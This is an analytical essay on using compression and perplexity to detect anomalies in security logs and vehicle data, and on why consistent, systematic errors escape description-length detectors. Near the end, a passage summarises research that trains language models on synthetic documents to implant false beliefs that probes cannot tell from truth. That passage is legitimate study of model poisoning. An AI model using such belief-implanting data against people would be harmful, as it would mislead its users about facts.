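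In October 2026 they proved an exact relation between predictors and order-preserving compressors, which give texts in alphabetical order codewords in the same order. If a predictor's average loss is within δ bits of the lowest possible, arithmetic coding turns it into an order-preserving compressor whose average code length is within δ + 2 bits of that minimum. An order-preserving compressor within δ bits of the minimum also gives a predictor within δ bits of it.

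The second construction feeds random bits to the decompressor, which produces each text x with a probability of at least 2^(−length of its code). Because the code preserves order, all the random strings that lead to texts with a given beginning lie in one interval. A binary search finds the ends of this interval, whose width is the probability of that beginning. The probability of a next token is the width for the beginning with that token added, divided by the width for the beginning without it.

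Without order preservation, the relation fails if one-way functions exist. Suppose a pseudorandom generator expands a random seed of n bits into 2n bits, and each record is those 2n bits followed by the seed. A compressor can store only the seed, because the decompressor can run the generator. But a predictor reaches the 2n bits before the seed, and they look random to any efficient predictor, so it needs about 2n bits for a record that the compressor stores in n. If one-way functions do not exist, even in a slightly weaker form, any efficient compressor yields a nearly equivalent predictor.

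The theorem is about average code lengths over texts from the source, so it doesn't apply to a line from elsewhere. If we mix a perfect model of normal log lines equally with a model that always prints one particular attack line, each normal line takes at most one extra bit, so the mixture still compresses normal logs very well. But the attack line takes only one bit, so a detector that flags long codes would rank it among the most normal lines.

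### How one token changes the perplexity of a line

Most detectors divide a line's code length by its number of tokens and report the perplexity, which is two to the power of this average. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to a log line about a scheduled backup:

| Token | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| cron | 1/8 | 3 |
| started | 1/2 | 1 |
| backup | 1/4 | 2 |
| .sh | nearly 1 | 0 |
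| as | nearly 1 | 0 |
| user | nearly 1 | 0 |
| root | 1/4 | 2 |
| end of line | nearly 1 | 0 |

The line takes 8 bits, or one bit per token, so its perplexity is 2. Now replace "backup" with "payload", which has a probability of 1/16,384, and assume that the other probabilities stay the same. The odd token takes 14 bits instead of 2, which raises the perplexity to 5.7. The same change has much less effect in a long line:

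| Line | Tokens | Total bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short line | 8 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Short line with an uncommon user name | 8 | 12 | 2.8 |
| Short line with "payload" | 8 | 20 | 5.7 |
| Ordinary long line | 200 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Long line with "payload" | 200 | 212 | 2.1 |

The long line with "payload" has a lower perplexity than a short line with an uncommon user name, so it ranks as more normal. Ranking by total bits does not fix this, because the ordinary long line would then rank as far more anomalous than the short line with "payload". *ADALog* (2025) found that anomalies often appear as low probabilities at a few positions within a line, which averaging over the line can dilute.

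A detector can instead check each prediction separately. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes LogGPT, which checks whether the next log entry is among the K entries the model ranks as most likely. Predictable entries cannot dilute a surprising one under this rule, but applied to single tokens it would raise constant alarms at random identifiers, because a random three-digit number takes about 10 bits every time. A detector could avoid these alarms by subtracting the average surprise the model predicts at each position from the actual surprise. The predicted average is also about 10 bits for the random number, but much less for the name of a script.

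### Intrusions in the ATLAS logs

In *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) tested perplexity on ATLAS, a collection of Windows audit, DNS and Firefox logs from ten staged intrusions. Six of the intrusions involve several computers and four involve one. The logs contain about 3.2 million entries, which average about 670 characters, and 5.7% of the entries belong to attacks.

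Their detector, CAPTAIN, scores each entry using earlier ones as context. A small network, DistilBERT, converts the entries into vectors, and a second network, the Q-Former, condenses these into a fixed number of context tokens. Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, uses the context tokens to compute the perplexity of the current entry. A filter then averages the scores of neighbouring entries, because attack entries tend to come in bursts. The researchers trained the Q-Former on 200,000 benign entries and then all three networks on 60,000.

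CAPTAIN uses no attack labels, but its score is not a pure code length. The Q-Former also reads the current entry and is trained to help the language model reproduce it. Someone decoding a compressed log would not have the entry yet, so a real code would also have to include the context tokens. The score therefore partly measures how well the networks can reconstruct an entry from a summary of it. A language model without the Q-Former is a cleaner test of the principle. Training it on benign logs improved its detection, but it remained less accurate than CAPTAIN.

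The baseline was AIRTAG, which represents each log entry as a vector and draws a boundary around the benign ones. While reproducing its results, Otsu and colleagues found that its input files still contained the correct labels, marked by a plus or minus sign at the end of each line. They removed the labels. They also renamed malicious files and addresses in the training data because the same names appeared in the test data.

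The table gives the AUROC averaged over the ten intrusions. The researchers subtracted any score below 0.5 from 1, so 0.254 became 0.746. A user without labels would not know when to do this, so the last two columns give the averages of the unchanged scores.

| Input | AIRTAG, printed | CAPTAIN, printed | AIRTAG, not reversed | CAPTAIN, not reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated entries, up to 32 tokens | 0.958 | 0.983 | 0.958 | 0.983 |
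| Curated entries, up to 64 tokens | 0.798 | 0.961 | 0.779 | 0.961 |
| Nearly raw entries, up to 512 tokens | 0.684 | 0.929 | 0.638 | 0.880 |

CAPTAIN's advantage on the nearly raw entries is large even without reversal. Part of its accuracy comes from the smoothing filter, which raised the printed average from 0.889 to 0.929. The amount of context had a smaller effect. In a separate comparison, the average was 0.866 with no earlier entries, 0.886 with one and 0.871 with nine.

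The attacks in ATLAS are also unusually easy to recognise. Every malicious entry contains one of three strings, such as "payload.exe", and unfamiliar names raise perplexity. A detector that only looks for rare words might do well too, but the researchers did not test one. The number of false alarms is still high. On the first intrusion, CAPTAIN's AUROC is 0.951, so on average about 13,000 benign entries rank above each attack entry.

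### Vehicle messages with unreliable labels

In *Good Enough to Learn* (Bogdan, Cazacu and Vasilie, 2025), engineers at a Porsche subsidiary looked for delayed or missing messages between a vehicle's control units. An older rule-based system had marked some anomalies but missed others, so an unmarked message was not necessarily normal. The engineers first trained a language model with 0.4 billion parameters to predict all the messages, including the anomalous ones. They then continued training with an extra loss term that made the model less certain at the tokens the rules had marked, hoping that similar unmarked anomalies would also become harder to predict.

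The detector raises an alarm when perplexity stays above a threshold for several lines. It found 60% of the marked lines, and 90% of its alarms were on marked lines. When the researchers counted groups of consecutive anomalies instead, both figures were 81%. Some apparent false alarms may be real anomalies that the rules missed.

This detector scores by code length, but its model was trained on labels that indicate where the codes should be long. The results therefore do not show how well ordinary prediction would work. The only evidence for that is one demonstration with the first-stage model, in which perplexity rose when the researchers moved messages later in a file.

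The study also shows why perplexities are hard to compare. The researchers tried three ways of dividing a line into tokens and preferred the one with the lowest perplexity. In bits per line, however, that version comes last:

| Tokens per line | Perplexity | Bits per line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.2 |
| about 50 | 1.04 | 2.8 |

Fifty very predictable tokens take more bits than one less predictable token. But the version with one token per line has no token for a line with a new combination of values, which is a serious drawback.

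### Labelled classifiers and the log benchmarks

Much of the research on language models and logs does not use code length. Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, trained or prompted models to answer "normal" or "abnormal". Peng, Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion*, gave a model labelled examples and used the probability of its chosen label, not of the log line, as a measure of confidence. The type of network does not determine a detector's method. *LLM4Log* (2026), a systematic review, groups encoder-based detectors separately from those that predict the next token, but Li and colleagues also trained next-token models as classifiers.

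They used three public benchmarks. BGL and Thunderbird contain logs from supercomputers, and HDFS contains logs from a distributed file system.

| Benchmark | Log lines | Share of anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| BGL | 4.7 million | 7.3% of lines |
| HDFS | 11.2 million | 2.9% of sessions |
| Thunderbird | 211 million | 8.3% of lines |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-7B and Llama3-8B had an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.99 across the benchmarks, and the much smaller RoBERTa and DeBERTa averaged 0.98. Prompting without training gave only 0.58 to 0.61. These results show that labels are very useful, but the experiments did not test whether anomalies have long codes.

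High scores on these benchmarks can also reflect repetition. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, note that HDFS has only 29 types of event. When they divided its sessions at random, 99.95% of the test sessions had the same event counts as some training session. They made the tests harder by keeping HDFS sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split, and by testing on BGL logs only from a later period than the training logs. The table gives the F1 scores of four labelled classifiers.

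| Classifier | HDFS, random | HDFS, new counts | BGL, random | BGL, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event counts, logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.934 | 0.976 | 0.423 |
| Event counts, decision trees | 0.998 | 0.582 | 0.989 | 0.396 |
| Event order, recurrent network | 0.993 | 0.502 | 0.916 | 0.282 |
| Words in events, decision trees | 0.998 | 0.318 | 0.955 | 0.492 |

Li and colleagues also tested on later data, yet most of their trained models scored above 0.95 on BGL, possibly because pretrained models can interpret the wording of new messages. *FAME* (2026), a detector that sorts lines by meaning into kinds of failure, supports this explanation. In its BGL test, 79.8% of the anomalous lines had a form that did not occur during setup, and it detected 97.7% of them. But Li and colleagues' scores are not directly comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues, who judged windows of 100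 lines and used simpler models.

### False alarms and missed attacks

Perplexity measures how unfamiliar a line is, and unfamiliar lines are often harmless. On one of the ATLAS intrusions, CAPTAIN had an AUROC of 0.254, meaning it usually ranked attack entries as less anomalous than benign ones. The likely cause, according to Otsu and colleagues, is a large volume of benign entries that occur only in that data set, many of which had higher perplexities than the attack entries.

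A software update can make many harmless lines unfamiliar at once. In the BGL experiment by Xiao and colleagues, 1,222 of the 2,746 message types first appeared in the last 30% of the log. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes an abrupt change after an update, though in processor load instead of log text. Before the update, the load on a parking service stayed between 22% and 52%. Afterwards it repeatedly dropped to zero and rose to nearly 100%. The system recommends retraining only when three separate tests agree that normal behaviour has changed, which took about ten minutes. Retraining shortens the codes of the new normal lines, but also those of attack lines if an attack is already under way.

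Anomalies in the original training data cause the same problem. Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026), in *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, compared four simple detectors on seven sets of logs. Removing anomalies from the training data raised the average AUROC from 0.538 to 0.702. The effect was greatest on Spirit, a supercomputer log in which two thirds of the lines are anomalous, so a detector trained on all of them learns to treat anomalies as normal. Most detectors did well on HDFS even with anomalies in the training data, because anomalies are rare in that log.

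One of the four, the Rarity Model, averages −log of each word's frequency, much like the perplexity of a language model that ignores word order. It scored about 4.5 million BGL lines in under four seconds, but it ignores words absent from the training data, so the most surprising words add nothing to the score. A real code would need long codewords for them. Language models avoid this error by building unfamiliar words from smaller tokens.

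Attacks made of ordinary lines are even harder to detect. An intruder with a stolen password may log in, list files and copy them with the same commands as the account's owner. Each line has a short code, so a model can detect the attack only if the order or timing is unusual and the evidence fits within its context. Repetition can even shorten the codes. After many identical failed logins, a model with enough context predicts the next one easily, as does a compressor that keeps learning. Labels do not always help either. Peng and colleagues found message types in BGL that are normal in some entries and anomalous in others.

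### Do larger models detect better?

Larger models usually give shorter codes, but detection depends on the difference in code length between anomalies and normal lines. Suppose a small model encodes a normal line in 40 bits and an attack line in 60, while a larger model encodes them in 25 and 35. The gap shrinks from 20 bits to 10, so detection improves only if the variation in code length among normal lines shrinks by more than half. A model trained on a wide range of text may also assign short codes to the names of attack tools.

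Bogdan and colleagues also trained a larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters. Its perplexity was 1.03, compared with 1.53 for the smaller one, but it also had more training data, and they tested only the smaller model on anomalies. Otsu and colleagues compared how well CAPTAIN detected anomalies with models of different sizes. Its average AUROC was 0.900 with Qwen3-0.6B, 0.899 with a Llama model of one billion parameters and 0.887 with a Gemma model of the same size. The two larger models had been tuned for conversation, which may have put them at a disadvantage, so this is only weak evidence that size does not help.

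Li and colleagues compared three sizes of a single model, GPT-2, but trained them as classifiers:

| Benchmark | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| HDFS | 0.626 | 0.795 | 0.887 |
| Thunderbird | 0.103 | 0.979 | 0.980 |

Increasing model size helped on HDFS but not on BGL. On Thunderbird, the medium model found only 5% of the anomalies, although 96% of its alarms were correct. It may have missed the rest because of a poorly placed decision boundary rather than an inability to distinguish anomalous lines from normal ones.

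*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that language models that compress text better also do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. This result may not hold for anomaly detection, where better compressors have sometimes given less accurate compression distances. There is good evidence that larger models give shorter codes, but not yet that they make perplexity a better detector. A direct test would train several sizes of one model on the same benign logs, without labels, and compare their code lengths with their AUROC on the same attacks.

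## Errors that agree with one another

Most detectors based on code length treat disagreement with the rest of the data as a sign that something is wrong. This works when errors differ from one another. If many items contain the same mistake, the mistake becomes part of the pattern, as happens when an MDL method adds a fraud ring to its model. A short description is then evidence that the data are consistent, but not that they are true.

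### One hundred sums

Suppose a clerk has answered 100 sums such as 47 + 38, each of which needs a carry from the units to the tens. We know the questions, so we only have to describe the answers. Each answer is below 256, so it takes 8 bits to write out, and listing all 100 takes 800 bits. If every answer is correct and the rule for addition takes 20 bits to state, we can describe them all in 20 bits by stating the rule.

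Now suppose that 20 of the answers are wrong, each in a different way. A two-part code states the rule, marks which answers break it and writes those out in full. With one error in five answers, the mark takes 0.32 bits for a correct answer and 2.32 for a wrong one, or 72 bits in all. Writing out the wrong answers takes another 160 bits. Each wrong answer therefore takes 10.3 bits in total, compared with 0.3 for a correct one.

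If the 20 errors instead come from forgetting the carry, so that 47 + 38 becomes 75, a second rule covers all of them. Suppose this rule also takes 20 bits to state. A wrong answer then needs only its mark of 2.3 bits, which is 2 bits more than a right answer needs because the false rule is less common. Even this gap disappears if the clerk forgets the carry in exactly the 20 sums whose first number ends in 7. Stating that condition might take 10 bits, and then no answer needs a mark.

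| Errors | Rules (bits) | Marks (bits) | Answers written out (bits) | Total (bits) | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | – |
| 20 random errors | 20 | 72 | 160 | 252 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| 20 from one false rule | 40 | 72 | 0 | 112 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 20 from one false rule, in predictable places | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Stating the false rule shortens the description after only three errors, because writing out three answers takes 24 bits, more than stating the rule does. The code lengths also don't depend on which rule is correct. If the clerk forgot the carry in 80 of the sums, at unpredictable places, the 20 correct answers would take 2.3 bits each and rank as the outliers.

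### Models trained on right and wrong answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied the same contrast by training language models on texts that solve the same mathematical problem both correctly and incorrectly. In some texts the errors were random, and in others they followed a false rule for each kind of problem, such as computing a × b as a × (b − 1). The paper first appeared in March 2026, and the models in its successive versions range from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

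The November 2026 version of the paper shows that comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution is a biased test when errors can take many forms. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are divided equally among ten wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer is then more probable in every pair, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of the correct answer and all the wrong answers that the error generator can produce, and calculates the correct answer's share of the total, which is exactly 50% for a model that copies the frequencies.

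With random errors, the share was 59.0% for models with 86 million parameters, and smaller models showed no preference on the main set of texts. The pairwise test gave 87.4% for the 86-million-parameter models, which overstates the excess over chance about fourfold. With false rules, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, so the models did not filter out the errors. Krestnikov attributes the shares below 50% to differences in answer length.

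For outlier detection, however, the pairwise figure is more relevant, because a detector scores one particular answer. A random error has a long code if the model spreads its probability over many possible errors, even if those errors together receive half the total probability.

Another experiment kept the same wrong answers in the score but varied whether the model could learn which of them would appear for a given problem. When this was learnable, the correct share in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters fell from 5 points above the baseline to 7 points below it. This resembles the last row of the table of sums, where the location of the errors is predictable. The models still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong answer the rule selected, so they had not simply adopted the false rule. They also filtered out one kind of error that followed a single rule,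 so consistency does not always prevent an error from being filtered out.

An earlier version of the paper varied the proportion of correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, assigned the higher probability to the correct solution.

| Correct solutions in the training text | Random errors | False rules |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 47% |
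| 40% | 79% | 28% |
| 30% | 75% | 15% |
| 20% | 69% | 10% |

When errors are random, each wrong answer stays rare even if most solutions are wrong, so a detector could still find many of these errors. A false rule produces only one wrong answer per problem, so the variety of errors does not bias the pairwise test, and the answer from the more common rule is judged more probable. When 20% of solutions are correct, a detector that flags the less probable answer would flag the correct one in about 90% of pairs.

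The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. In a test with short descriptions of invented animals, plants, minerals and potions, the correct outcome won 57.7% of pairs against random errors and 46.6% against a false set of rules. Krestnikov also used Wikipedia text, where a false statement can take a great many forms, so a pairwise score can favour the true version for the same reason as in mathematics. Another experiment trained models with 490 million parameters on educational web pages mixed with artificial mathematics. Its results are pairwise scores from two training runs, and the paper labels them descriptive.

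### The prediction that failed

If description length explains these results, a false rule that takes more bits to state should be easier to filter out. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that store more and more constants. Forgetting the carry requires no stored constants, but subtracting a different number for each possible last digit requires ten, or 80 bits at 8 bits each. The correct answer's share should therefore have risen as the rules became longer.

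In this experiment and another designed to identify a compression mechanism, the pairwise scores went up, but the share stayed flat or fell. Both would have looked like successes on the pairwise test alone. An earlier version of the paper had reported a rise in pairwise scores when each error came from one of several false rules chosen at random. The correct solution won 46.6% of pairs with one false rule, 77.6% with two and 88.3% with ten. But with ten rules, each wrong answer appears in only about 5% of the solutions, so a model that copies frequencies would also produce a rise. Krestnikov now calls compression "motivation, not a measured mechanism".

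The shortest description of the data makes this failure less surprising. When half the solutions are correct and half follow a false rule, a two-part code states both rules and uses one bit per solution to choose between them. Making the false rule 80 bits longer adds less than a thousandth of a bit per solution in a text with 100,000 of them, and the probabilities stay at one half. With random errors, the best code also gives the correct answer a probability of one half, because any other split would make the encoded data longer on average. MDL therefore explains why a particular random error has a long code, but not why the correct share was 59% instead of 50%. The cause may lie in how networks of limited size learn, but the study does not identify it.

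### Does a richer body of data expose a false rule?

A larger body of data may not expose a false rule. The rule will conflict with other facts, and describing the conflicts takes bits, but it takes many bits only if the conflicts are irregular. If someone counts the objects behind each of the clerk's sums, the counts will disagree with the 20 wrong answers. But a forgotten carry always makes the answer 10 too low, so one further rule describes all the disagreements.

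The earlier version of Krestnikov's paper tested this reply in several ways. The first test added observations, such as a count of 50 objects next to the false result 10 × 5 = 40. This had almost no effect, even when half the problems included them. The average loss on false solutions exceeded that on correct ones by at most 0.0008, compared with 0.0115 for random errors. The false result was always too low by the first number, a regularity the model could also learn. Adding a different excuse for each discrepancy did not help either. When the models were later tested on problems without observations, the correct solution had the lower loss in only 48.2% of pairs.

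Checks within each problem worked better. The text might carry out a chain of calculations and then undo each step, or solve an equation and substitute the solution back. A correct solution leaves a remainder of zero, while a false one leaves a number that depends on the problem. With these checks, the smallest model assigned the correct solution a higher probability in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 44.3% without them. The rate ranged from 95.8% for reversed arithmetic to 34.8% for predictions from tangent lines. The overall rate fell to 64.2% at 11 million parameters and 60.6% at 86 million, though the last figure comes from only two training runs and every model trained for the same number of steps.

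These are pairwise scores, so they do not show that the models gave correct solutions more than half of the total probability. A model that cannot predict the false remainder spreads its probability over many numbers, and a correct solution ending in zero can then receive the higher probability in most pairs. This still helps a detector, because an unpredictable remainder makes the false solution's code longer. But anyone who knows the false rule can calculate the remainder, so an ideal compressor would need no extra bits for it, and the check exposes the error only while the model cannot do the calculation.

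More data can also favour a true rule over a simpler false one. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a two-part code to describe when this happens. A learner moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once the feature saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model. Suppose the true rule is 50 bits longer than the shortcut, one case in 100 separates them, and the true rule saves 8 bits on each such case. The true rule then gives the shorter description after about 625 cases. If no case separates them, or if the cases that should separate them contain the same error, more data will not help. Kasetty and colleagues also predict that more data sometimes leads a learner to complex but unreliable cues.

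Large language models provide a test with much more background knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 40,000 artificial documents supporting a false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. When questioned, the model often abandoned claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. It usually maintained plausible false claims, even when a second model argued against them. In a separate test with a smaller model, simple classifiers trained on its internal activations could not distinguish the most plausible false claims from true ones. These experiments did not measure code lengths, but they suggest that a rich body of knowledge protects mainly against errors that conflict with much of it.

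### Agreement as evidence

Philosophers have long debated whether agreement is evidence of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes the view that coherence justifies a belief from the view that coherence makes it true. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that coherence by itself cannot make a belief more probable. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* explains that he thought agreeing reports support a conclusion only if each has some credibility of its own.

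Suppose two witnesses name the same car out of 1,000. If each independently has a 10% chance of being right and otherwise picks one of the other 999 cars at random, the probability that they named the right car is about 92%. If both are guessing, it is still one in 1,000. If the second witness repeats the first one's answer, it is still 10%. Agreement is strong evidence in the first case because independent errors rarely coincide. Systematic errors are not independent, because the same cause produces the error in every item that contains it.

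*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for labelling data without human help that has the same strength and weakness. It searches for the set of labels that a language model can best predict from one another, which amounts to minimising the bits needed to encode each label given the rest. Giving every item the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the method adds logical constraints, such as that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. On tests of common misconceptions and school mathematics, these labels trained a model as well as the correct labels did. But when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

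The first two tests had favourable conditions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods on data with a second pattern more prominent than truth. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Labels based on political leaning can be as consistent with one another as labels based on accuracy.

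A detector based on description length therefore needs evidence from outside the data to catch a systematic error. For the clerk's sums, this could be a calculator, and for a set of sensors with the same fault, an instrument calibrated separately. The check has to be independent, because a second clerk who also forgets the carry would confirm the wrong answers. It doesn't have to cover every item, though. If we recalculate ten of the 100 sums, chosen at random, we have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20 errors. Finding a random error lets us correct only that answer, but if the errors all come from a forgotten carry, one can be enough to reveal the rule, and we can then test the other answers against it.
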